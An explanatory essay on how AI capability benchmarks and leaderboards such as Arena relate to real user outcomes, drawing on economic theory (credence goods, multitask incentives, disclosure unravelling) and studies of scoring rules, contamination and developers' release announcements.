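# AI benchmarks, user outcomes and the incentives of developers

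## What benchmark scores measure and what users need to know

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do on their own. Most new benchmarks test large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions, write software or carry out longer jobs for a user. When a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic releases a new model, it publishes a release announcement (a blog post or press release), and benchmark scores usually take up a good part of it. Developers will pay for a good score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to do well on a single test, ARC-AGI.

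A law firm choosing an AI assistant for its clerks wants to know about user outcomes, meaning what changes for a person or organisation that uses an AI product, such as hours saved, work that a client accepts, a correct decision, or harm. Developers publish far less about these outcomes than about test scores. A published figure that estimates a user outcome is an outcome measure. Whether developers should publish outcome measures alongside their test scores depends partly on how much users can already learn from the scores.

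### Tasks, scoring rules and held-out answers

Eriksson and colleagues trace the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where a groove cut in a surface held a levelling rod and gave surveyors a fixed point for measuring heights. In AI, the fixed point is a set of questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks down a well-known benchmark, GSM8K, into the ability it tests, its tasks and its scoring rule. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, using word problems from grade-school mathematics. It scores by exact match, so a model earns the point only if its short final answer equals the stored one. In an invented problem of the same type, a baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70, and the model must say how many remain. It earns the point for "26", but gets nothing for "about 25" or for sensible working that ends in a slip. The model's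 score is the share of problems on which it earns the point.

A computer can check for exact matches without a human marker, which probably explains why the method is popular. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81% used it for at least some of their scoring. Other benchmarks give partial credit, or use human raters or a second language model to score the answers.

Benchmarks don't work if the model has already seen the answers. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the standard precaution. Researchers split their data into a training set and a test set. Model builders can use the training set however they like, and researchers rank the models by their scores on the test set. A model that had only memorised its training examples would do badly, because the test examples are new to it. A public ranking of models, by benchmark score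 or by votes, is called a leaderboard.

This precaution is harder to maintain with language models because they learn from text that developers collect from the web, where test questions also circulate. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can therefore happen unintentionally. A contaminated score partly reflects what the model remembers. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) mentions a widely used training collection that turned out to contain examples from GLUE, an older test of language understanding.

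### Why shared tests took hold

In the early 1960s, several American laboratories were working on ways for computers to read handwriting, but each tested its method on its own samples, so researchers had to take one another's word for the results. Orr and Kang describe how two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, stored the 1,800 characters on punch cards, and tested other people's methods on them. One method that had scored 78.4% in its inventors' own tests scored 19.6% on the shared cards. Highleyman then mailed the cards to anyone who would pay for copying and postage, but warned that a proper standard should be more complete. Bledsoe, one of the method's inventors, later trained it on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, which is probably the first documented use of a held-out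 test set.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had spent millions on AI in the 1960s and got little back. In 1986 its project manager Charles Wayne introduced what became known as the Common Task Framework, which combined a precisely defined task, shared data and a neutral body, the national standards institute, to run the tests. Funders therefore no longer had to rely on laboratories' own accounts of their progress. Some researchers complained that it was like first grade again, but laboratories were soon testing their own systems every hour, and a few joined in without DARPA money. In DARPA's first speech-to-text benchmark, in 1987, state-of-the-art AI failed to beat supposedly "dumb" statistical methods, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

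Benchmarks are still attractive for mostly the same reasons. They are cheap and quick to run, anyone with the questions can repeat them, and firms can compare results without sharing anything else. A developer can run one repeatedly while a model is still in training. To study real users, researchers have to recruit people and wait to see what happens to them, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

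ImageNet, a test of image classification, set off the deep learning boom in 2012, when an eight-layer neural network beat every rival by a wide margin. MMLU, released in 2020, tests language models with exam-style questions in 57 subjects. In 2023, Google presented its first Gemini model as the first model to exceed human performance on it. Neither benchmark still challenges the best models, and Quanta Magazine reports that new benchmarks for language models now appear and are beaten "with clockwork regularity". The case for a new algorithm still rests largely on beating the best previous score, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

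### Proxies and the law that bears Goodhart's name

Researchers can't observe "reasoning" directly, as they can a person's height, so they use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for it. GSM8K's word problems, for example, are a proxy for mathematical reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls qualities like reasoning "constructs", a term from the social sciences. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of traits such as personality, and they check it partly by comparing tests. Two tests of the same ability should rank people in much the same way, and a test of a different ability should not simply reproduce that ranking.

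A benchmark's validity can fail for mundane reasons. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because AIME forbids calculators, its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is poor evidence of how well a model handles the awkward numbers an accountant would care about. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) makes a broader criticism of ImageNet and GLUE, which researchers had come to treat as measures of general visual or linguistic ability. It argues that any finite collection of examples is specific to its makers' choices, so none can stand for "understanding" in general. The paper objects to the size of the claims made for these tests, without denying that the tests are useful, and the same objection applies to newer and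 harder ones.

Competition adds a further difficulty because a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for raising it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Even without cheating, a developer who studies which kinds of question earn points, and trains the model on more of them, may raise the score faster than the underlying ability. Hardt lists this among the standard criticisms of benchmarks, along with the poor transfer of results to the real world. Yet Hardt also calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", as reported in Quanta Magazine, and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. A score can be a good way to pick the better of two models even if it poorly describes what either will do for a user.

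### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena, a prominent leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks models by users' votes rather than against an answer key. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models reply side by side, and the visitor picks the better reply or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. By 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

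Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that resembles the rating of chess players. It assigns each model a strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then, in the form that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, give,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

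Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a lead of one unit gives the stronger model a 73% chance. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, and the models are ranked by those strengths. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that this method assumes that the sample of match-ups is unbiased and that a chain of comparisons links every model to every other. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the ranking, and the calculation gives extra weight to rare pairings. Developers may also test several unreleased variants in private, which gives them one way to manipulate the ranking.

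Gaps between models on LMArena's leaderboard look bigger than they are. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* includes a sample ranking from July 2025 data in which Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 1,124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash came tenth with 1,061. If those points follow the chess convention, under which a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one, the leader would win only about 59% of its votes against the tenth model, excluding ties. The scores are also subject to sampling error, and Arena now publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst places a model could hold given the margins of error on all the scores. By that rule, Grok 4, which ranked third in the sample, could have placed anywhere from second to eighth among the ten.

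An Arena vote records which answer a person preferred on reading it. In 2024 Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to fact-check both answers in a sample of 160 contests and choose the better one. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. That agreement is respectable, but the researchers attributed the gap mostly to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. Arena has changed a good deal since then. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began correcting one new stream of votes for a tendency to favour the answer on the left. In July it launched a ranking that takes account of factual accuracy as well as preference, which suggests that votes alone did not adequately capture accuracy.

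### From a model's ability to a user's result

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit. The model has to know the law, and the product around it may or may not let it search for current rules or read the lease. The tenant has to mention the facts that matter, such as when the tenancy began, and may not know which those are. The tenant may then act on the answer, misread it or ignore it. Finally, the landlord may or may not return the deposit. A test that gives the model a complete, well-written question measures whether the model knows the law, but the question already includes the facts a tenant might leave out.

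The usual measures reach different distances along this path.

| Measure | What someone records | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | Correct answers to fixed questions | The model, sometimes with tools |
| Preference vote | Which of two answers a person likes better | The answer, at the moment of reading |
| Usage | Return visits, messages, thumbs-up ratings | The user's decision to keep using the product |
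| Expert acceptance | Whether a professional would accept the work | The finished work, before anyone relies on it |
| Uplift | How much better people perform a task with the system than without it | What the user asks and does with the answer |
| Lasting consequence | Money, health or skill some time later | What follows |

This order is approximate. Usage depends on real customers, while expert acceptance often does not, but the tenant may come back every day to a chatbot that gives pleasant but wrong advice. Expert reviewers would catch the wrong advice but would not notice that tenants keep forgetting to mention the date.

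A model is hard to separate from the product built on it. An agent, a system that carries out a task through many actions, consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Arena designed its Agent Arena leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, with this in mind. It assigned models to sessions at random and recorded signals such as whether users marked the task a success, whether they praised or complained, and whether they accepted a fix after correcting the agent. Random assignment makes it possible to attribute differences in those signals to the model. These signals are closer to a user outcome than a vote between two answers is, because many of these users had a job to finish. But the record stops when the session ends, so it misses problems found later, such as an error in a spreadsheet that the user was initially happy with.

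In an older case, an improvement on a test never reached customers. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could improve the accuracy of its recommendation system by 10% on held-out ratings. A team did it in 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms. Netflix paid the prize but never used the winning system. Orr and Kang recount that its engineers judged the extra accuracy not worth the work of running the system, and that by then customers were streaming films, so the company could observe what they did instead of predicting how many stars they would give.

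In an invented example, a model gives the right answer 95% of the time when it has the facts, users supply the facts 70% of the time, and they follow the answer 75% of the time. If a case ends well only when all three things happen, and the probabilities multiply, about 50% of cases end well (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.75). Raising the model's accuracy to 99% would remove four-fifths of its errors and look impressive on a leaderboard, but the share of cases that end well would rise only to 52%. Even a perfect model would reach only 52.5% if users behaved as before. If the model stayed at 95% but users supplied the facts 85% of the time, perhaps because the product asked for missing ones, the share would rise to 61%.

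The result depends heavily on the assumption that the steps multiply. This holds if users are equally likely to follow good and bad answers, but real users may do better or worse than that. With the same three rates, 67% of cases would end well if everyone who ignored the answer had received a useless one, and 42% would if they had all received a correct one. A more capable model may also detect that a date is missing and prompt the user for it. Better ability would then raise the second rate along with the first, and users would gain more than two points.

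## Theory: why competition settles on scores

### Buyers who can't judge what they bought

A law firm that has paid for an AI assistant for a year knows what it cost and how often the clerks opened it, but not whether it missed a clause in a contract, because such an error may surface in a dispute years later, or never. The firm also doesn't know how a rival product would have done on the same contracts. Economists call a product like this a credence good. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the category in 1973 to two older ones, goods that buyers can judge before paying and goods they can judge by using them.

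Dulleck et al., in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish two uses of the term "credence goods". Some economists apply it to goods whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase, such as tuna sold as dolphin-friendly. Others apply it to goods whose buyers notice how well off they end up but never learn which quality they needed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, use the second sense, and a repair shop is a typical case. A driver whose car runs again can't tell whether it needed the new engine on the bill or only an adjustment. AI products fit both descriptions. The law firm can't cheaply check the contract reviews, and if it pays for a developer's most expensive model, it may never find out whether a cheaper one would have done the same work.

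Buyers who know less than the seller seem to get a worse deal. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. But their theory also gives conditions under which sellers behave honestly. Customers must have similar needs, and it must be costly to get a diagnosis from one expert and the repair from another. Buyers must also be able either to verify which treatment they received or to hold the seller liable for too little treatment. A law firm that could recover its losses whenever its AI assistant missed a clause would have much less need to know in advance how good the assistant was.

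The quality of AI is sometimes easy to see. A programmer whose new code crashes finds out within minutes and can switch to another assistant the same afternoon. Where errors stay hidden for longer, buyers rely instead on signals they can see before they pay, such as test scores, a leaderboard, a colleague's recommendation or the developer's name. The theory of credence goods explains why buyers would want a public signal, but not why scores would be the most important one.

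### What happens to the work that tests miss

If buyers respond to the qualities they can see, developers have a reason to work on those qualities, perhaps at the expense of all others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem for employees with more than one task. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Some teachers cheated, including one in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 passing pupils the answers to a statewide test.

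A small version of their model fits an AI developer. The developer chooses an amount of effort s to spend on what tests show, such as solving harder mathematics problems, and an amount u to spend on what only users notice, such as asking a tenant for a missing date. Its payoff is

b·s + g·u − ½(s² + u² + 2k·s·u).

The first two terms are rewards. Each unit of s brings in b, because customers, investors and the press respond to scores. Each unit of u brings in g, through users who stay or tell their friends. The last term is the cost. Because s and u are squared, each further unit of effort costs more than the one before. The number k, between −1 and 1, sets how much one kind of work affects the cost of the other. When k is positive, the two compete for the same engineers and computing power, so more of one makes the other more expensive.

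The developer keeps adding effort of each kind until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. One more unit of s costs s + ku, and one more unit of u costs u + ks. The developer therefore stops where

b = s + ku and g = u + ks.

The second equation gives u = g − ks. Putting that into the first gives b = s + kg − k²s, and the same steps work with the two kinds of effort swapped. The result is

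s = (b − kg) / (1 − k²) and u = (g − kb) / (1 − k²).

The reward for scores, b, appears in the formula for u with a minus sign whenever k is positive. A bigger reward for scores therefore reduces the work that only users notice, even though the reward for that work hasn't changed. The numbers below are invented to show how strong the effect can be.

| k | Reward for scores (b) | Reward for unseen work (g) | Effort on scores (s) | Effort on unseen work (u) |
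|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

With k at 0.5, a 20% rise in the reward for scores reduces unseen work to zero. Users are not necessarily worse off, because they also benefit from the work that tests show. Between the first two rows, s rises by 0.27 and u falls by 0.13, so users lose overall only if a unit of unseen work is worth more than two units of tested work to them. (For other positive values of k, the break-even figure is 1/k.) Someone who thinks that test scores mostly track usefulness can therefore accept the algebra and still expect users to gain.

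The last two rows are more favourable still. When k is negative, each kind of work makes the other easier, and a bigger prize for scores increases both. This is plausible, since training a model to reason more carefully about mathematics might also make it better at noticing that a tenant has left out a date. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly conclude that the case for rewarding teachers for test results gets stronger if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking. Much of the disagreement about benchmarks is probably about whether k is positive or negative.

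Where the tasks do compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom often recommend weaker rewards for the measured one, and in some cases a fixed wage. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. With a bonus, the builder would work faster but with less care and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't measure. Commercial building contracts do include such clauses, because the work is more standardised and the customer can specify and monitor its quality.

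An employer can decide to pay less for test results, but in the AI market b depends on the choices of many buyers, investors and journalists, none of whom can lower it alone. The remaining option is to raise g, the reward for currently unseen work. Buyers can reward that work only once they can see it, which is the simplest theoretical argument for publishing outcome measures. In the third row, raising g to 1 increases u from 0.13 to 0.67 but lowers s from 0.93 to 0.67, so a developer that responded to such a reward might fall in the leaderboards.

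The same reasoning also applies to outcome measures. If developers published the hours their products saved users, and buyers rewarded them for it, developers would have a reason to neglect whatever that figure missed, such as skills that users lose when they stop practising. Publishing an outcome measure changes which parts of developers' work buyers can see, but other parts remain unseen.

### A scoring rule that pays for guessing

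In the effort model, working to raise test scores is harmless in itself. But a scoring rule can also reward behaviour that users would pay to avoid. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models present as fact. Most of the team worked at OpenAI.

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% confident in its best guess scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so guessing scores higher, as it would even at 1% confidence. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess averages 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 points, and the model does better to say "I don't know". The tenant from the earlier example would probably prefer that answer too, since acting on an invented deadline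 could cost the whole deposit.

The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. With a penalty of L points and a probability p of being right, a guess is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of one point sets the threshold at 50%, three points at 75% and nine points at 90%. A test designer who wants a threshold of t should set the penalty at t/(1 − t).

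Kalai and colleagues checked how ten well-known benchmarks score "I don't know". Nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give it no credit. These include GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

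Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how scoring by accuracy alone can affect a ranking. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. By accuracy alone, the older model ranks two points higher despite making nearly three times as many errors. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. Penalties also have a weakness, because a model that refused every question would score zero and beat them both.

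Neither model was told about a penalty, so neither could adjust to it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, proposes stating the scoring rule in each question. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as students do in exams that announce their marking scheme. The team also tried a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. Over SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, this reduced all four models' errors but also their correct answers, so a developer choosing between versions by accuracy would have rejected the remedy for every model.

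This shows that the usual rule rewards guessing, but not how many of the falsehoods users encounter come from that reward. Kalai and colleagues themselves trace part of the problem to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern and may appear only once in the training data. The researchers show that a model will get many of these wrong even if every document in that data is correct. OpenAI also released gpt-5-thinking-mini although the model's caution lowered its accuracy score, so the reward for a high score evidently wasn't the only consideration.

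### Why the best developer may stay silent

If outcomes matter so much to buyers, the developer whose users do best should want to tell them so. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom (co-author of the effort model) each published a version of this argument in 1981. It also implies that nearly every seller should disclose, including mediocre ones.

In a simple example, five developers' products give a good result to 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of users. Buyers know these figures but not which developer each belongs to. If no developer publishes its figure, buyers expect the average, 70%, from each, so the developer at 90% gains by publishing. Buyers then expect 65% from the other four, so the developer at 80% publishes too. The average of the silent developers falls to 60%, and the developer at 70% publishes, followed by the one at 60%. In this process, which economists call unravelling,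 only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers can work out its figure anyway.

This result depends on conditions that the AI market may not meet. One is that developers can cheaply produce figures that buyers trust. Benchmarks meet this condition far better than studies of users do. Suppose a credible study costs a developer as much as it would gain from a 12-point rise in what buyers expect. The developers at 90% and 80% still publish. The one at 70% doesn't, because it would gain only 10 points over the 60% that buyers expect from developers that don't publish. If the study costs the equivalent of 25 points, nobody publishes, because even the best developer is only 20 points above the average.

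Buyers also need a common measure. If one developer reports the hours its product saves programmers and another reports the share of customer complaints its product resolves, a buyer can't rank them. A shared definition wouldn't fully solve this, because a developer whose customers are mostly experts may report better results than a rival with a better product but less experienced users. The developer with the best product might therefore know that it looks mediocre in the published figures.

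Finally, buyers must treat silence as bad news. This is natural in a market where most sellers disclose, but when nobody does, buyers may assume that a silent developer never measured its outcomes, and they may be right. Buyers' lack of suspicion doesn't fully explain why the best developer says nothing, though. If buyers expected 70% from every silent developer, no matter who else published, the developers at 80% and 90% would still gain by publishing. Their silence needs another cause, such as the cost of a study, a lack of trust in the result, or ignorance of their own rank. The first to publish also takes a risk, because a success rate of 90% means that one user in ten had a bad result, and journalists would have no rival's figure to compare it with.

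Test scores also come closer to meeting the other two conditions, because every developer can run the same test and buyers may notice when a well-known benchmark is missing from a release announcement. The argument helps explain why developers publish many scores and few outcomes, without assuming that anyone set out to mislead. If it is right, an outside body could start the unravelling by defining a common measure or lowering the cost of verification.

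### Competition on a shared leaderboard

Once every developer publishes the same kind of score, each one's reward depends on what its rivals do. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, describe this as a contest. Each developer divides its investment among several capabilities, such as coding, mathematics and writing. Its payoff is

its weighted share of wins against rivals, averaged over all rivals − the cost of its total investment.

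The leaderboard assigns each capability a weight, and the weights add up to one. On each capability, the chance of beating a rival depends on the gap between the two developers' levels, as in the Bradley-Terry formula that Arena uses. Developers differ in how well they turn money into each capability. Raman and colleagues look for equilibria, sets of plans in which no developer could do better by changing only its own plan. They prove that an equilibrium exists if the returns to further investment diminish fast enough.

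If two developers have the same technology, there is an equilibrium in which they build models with identical strengths. If their technologies are nearly the same, their models will be nearly the same too, provided small differences don't set off large changes in investment. A developer specialises when it has a large enough advantage in one area. In one of the paper's examples, two developers compete on two equally weighted capabilities, and each gets four times as much from money spent on its stronger one. Each invests only in its stronger capability, and wins two-thirds of the comparisons there and one-third of those on the other. Investing in the weaker capability as well wouldn't pay, because the first small sum spent on it would return only half of what it cost.

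Each developer in that example wins half of its comparisons overall, the same share it would have won if neither had invested anything. Users still benefit from the investment if the two capabilities are useful to them, so this kind of competition can be good for customers even when it gives no competitor a lead.

Developers with very different technologies can also end up with similar models. In a second example, the leaderboard gives one capability a weight of 0.65 and the other 0.35. Both developers concentrate on the capability with more weight, though they invest in different ways, and their finished models have a nearly identical balance of strengths. Whoever sets the weights therefore influences what developers build, so it matters how a leaderboard chooses its categories.

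Developers' performance levels can converge while their strengths stay distinct. Raman and colleagues show that gaps to the leader shrink to zero if returns diminish with cumulative investment and developers keep improving most where they are furthest behind. Arena ratings and usage data up to September 2026 broadly match this pattern, with narrower gaps at the top and some lasting differences between developers, though Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused it.

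A crowded top of the leaderboard may also matter in the effort model. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a small improvement raises a model's chance of winning most when the two models are level, by about 2.4 times as much as when one leads by two units and already wins 88% of comparisons. The reward b for a slightly better score may therefore rise as rivals draw closer, and if k is positive, developers would then do less of the work that tests miss. Raman and colleagues don't make this argument and couldn't test it, because every capability in their contest appears on the leaderboard. They also note that a difference in measured strengths may not lead to any difference in user outcomes.

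Better information wouldn't guarantee good results for users either. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies platforms that choose which AI model to offer. Users have no trouble judging quality and always pick the platform that serves them best. In one example, two platforms serve two equally large groups of users. Each platform offers a model suited to a different group, and average quality is 0.85 out of 1. When a third model with broad appeal arrives, both platforms switch to it and average quality falls to 0.84. The loss is tiny, and the example was constructed to show that it can happen, but it disproves the general claim that more models or better-informed buyers must leave users better off.

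### Who pays for a good test

Both the effort model and the contest take the tests as given. Someone has to write them, though, and replace them when models have mastered the questions. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that private organisations will spend too little on this. They write a model's published score as

score = true quality + bias + noise / validity.

Bias covers any predictable error, such as the boost from contamination. Esposito and Zhang use "validity" to mean a test's power to tell leading models apart, which is narrower than construct validity. The lower the validity, the more random noise the score contains, and at low validity the noise hides the differences between models. A question separates two models only if its difficulty is close to what they can do, so questions that all models or no models answer correctly don't help. Each improvement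 in the best models therefore makes some questions too easy to separate them.

On this account, replacing the lost questions gets more expensive because fewer and fewer people can write ones that are hard enough. Everyone who relies on the scores benefits from better questions, including rival developers, regulators and customers, but most of them pay nothing. Suppose better questions would be worth $1 million to these groups together and would cost $300,000 to write. An organisation that could capture only a fifth of that value would lose $100,000 by writing them, so it doesn't. Economists call this underinvestment in a public good.

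The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the assumption about rising costs has only indirect support. Esposito and Zhang use pay data for more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts to train and evaluate AI. All of them earned more per hour, on average, than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. That fits a shortage of top experts. But micro1 sells the kind of labour the paper describes as scarce, and the data measure pay for difficult tasks in general, not the cost of writing a benchmark question.

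Esposito and Zhang add that a developer can gain by influencing a test's design instead of improving its model. It might push for more questions in areas where its model is strong, or for dropping questions the model does badly on. The temptation grows as more depends on the score. They recommend limiting it by keeping the live questions secret while publishing how the test works, who wrote it and how its makers check for contamination.

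Developers would probably underinvest in outcome measures too, because a developer that paid to establish a sound way of measuring hours saved would hand the method to its competitors. Unlike a fixed list of questions, though, such a measure would still leave room for improvement as models got better, since they could save more hours until they did the whole job.

### A simulated market for AI and its tests

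Keeping test questions secret is a common response to contamination. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation to study how this secrecy affects a market whose participants react to one another. The simulation included six AI developers, an organisation that runs the tests, four types of funder, a regulator, the media and 51 groups of buyers. Over 40 simulated months, developers divided their budgets between research, safety and product work, buyers switched suppliers, funders moved their money and the regulator responded to incidents. In one version, language models played the developers, funders and regulator. In another, all decisions followed fixed rules.

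Each developer has a level for each of six capabilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Benchmarks and buyers' needs are both represented as sets of weights on these six. Scores influence which developer a buyer chooses, but satisfaction depends on the developer's true capabilities, weighted by the buyer's needs. The gap for each benchmark is the published score minus the satisfaction of the buyers whose needs best matched the test. A positive gap means that the score overstated how satisfied those buyers were.

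They then compared a market in which all 13 benchmarks were public with one in which all were private. With language models making the decisions, the gap narrowed on ten benchmarks and widened on three: Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. The gap on these three widened in all ten runs. With fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine of the 13.

Clinical Reasoning illustrates the mechanism. The public version gives knowledge a weight of 0.65. The private version moves some of that weight to reasoning, where the simulated developers are stronger because the benchmarks as a whole reward it more. For example, using round numbers that aren't from the paper, a developer with 0.5 for knowledge and 0.7 for reasoning scores 0.57 on a test weighted 65% to knowledge and 35% to reasoning, but 0.60 on one weighted evenly. The score goes up although the model hasn't changed and its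 users are no happier.

The gap is partly built into the simulation, as Dave and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the six capabilities, the weights of each benchmark and the needs of each buyer, and calculated satisfaction from those choices without asking any real users. They also made a benchmark's weights change when it becomes private, to represent several real effects, such as reduced contamination. When they kept the weights the same and only made the results private, each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce.

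The researchers also scored the developers' final capabilities under both sets of weights, which reproduced the direction of the change on all 13 benchmarks. In the runs with fixed rules, 93% to 96% of the change came from the scoring, and on 11 benchmarks the switch to private tests had no detectable effect on what developers built. The main result is therefore much more about how the same models score on different tests than about how secrecy changes developers' behaviour. What happened during the simulation still mattered, because scoring the starting capabilities gave the wrong direction on three benchmarks.

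Some of the results depend on the researchers' choices. When they added a test of specialist knowledge to the opening set, Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the runs with fixed rules. When they counted only buyers with a strong need for safety, four of the 13 benchmarks changed category. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses. The hypothesis it supports best is that secrecy can make a test less representative of users' needs if the hidden version rewards different abilities. They leave compulsory disclosure by developers for future runs, so the simulation doesn't yet show whether publishing outcomes would help.

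### The size of the effect

The theory doesn't establish how large the effect is in the real market. In the effort model, with the rewards held at b = 1 and g = 0.6, effort on the unseen work is 0.83 if k is −0.2, 0.42 if k is 0.2 and 0.13 if k is 0.5. The theory gives no reason to prefer any of these values, and k may well vary by field. Tests that run a model's code resemble a programmer's job closely enough that raising scores might also improve the product. In legal advice to people who leave out important facts, the work that raises scores may have much less in common with the unseen work.

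To estimate k, researchers would need to know how developers move staff and computing power between tested and untested work when the rewards change. Outsiders can't observe that. The reward for scores is easier to study, because customers and investors who respond to a higher score affect sales, usage and funding, which can be measured.

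## Studies of release announcements: what developers report and leave out

If the unravelling argument is right, developers will publish many scores and few outcomes, and rivals will probably report the same well-known tests, since buyers may notice when one is missing. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined developers' release announcements from 2025. They found many scores, from 231 benchmarks across 139 model releases, but surprisingly little overlap in the benchmarks reported.

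### A long list with little in common

Baack and colleagues chose 11 developers that did well on Arena and appeared in Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Seven are American or European, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral, and four are Chinese, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. The researchers recorded by hand every benchmark named in each blog post or press release. They excluded system cards, the longer technical documents that developers often publish alongside a model. The announcements for 27 of the 139 releases named no benchmarks.

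Most of the benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of releases, the tenth most common in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. A buyer who picked two releases at random would find an AIME 2025 score for both about 22% of the time (0.468 squared).

These figures probably overstate the problem for most buyers. An obscure test of music recognition counts as much as AIME in the 63.2%, and the developer of an image generator has no reason to report a mathematics score. Releases of closed models, which customers can use only through a service, also have more benchmarks in common. Of the benchmarks reported for these models, 24% appeared in a single release, compared with 39% for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Still, a law firm that cares about one particular test will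 often find it missing from a model's announcement and have to look for an independent tester's result.

### Mathematics, and who writes the tests

Mathematics features heavily in the announcements, but its share depends on how it is counted. Baack and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into 22 categories according to what each test's creators said it measures. A benchmark could have several labels, and mathematics accounts for 41.7% of the labels on the 15 most popular benchmarks. Ten of the 15 have the mathematics label, including GPQA Diamond, which consists of chemistry, physics and biology questions according to the researchers' own breakdown. Only four (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH and HMMT 2025) are purely mathematical. In the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning, about 10% of the questions are on mathematics, compared with 12% on business and 7% on law.

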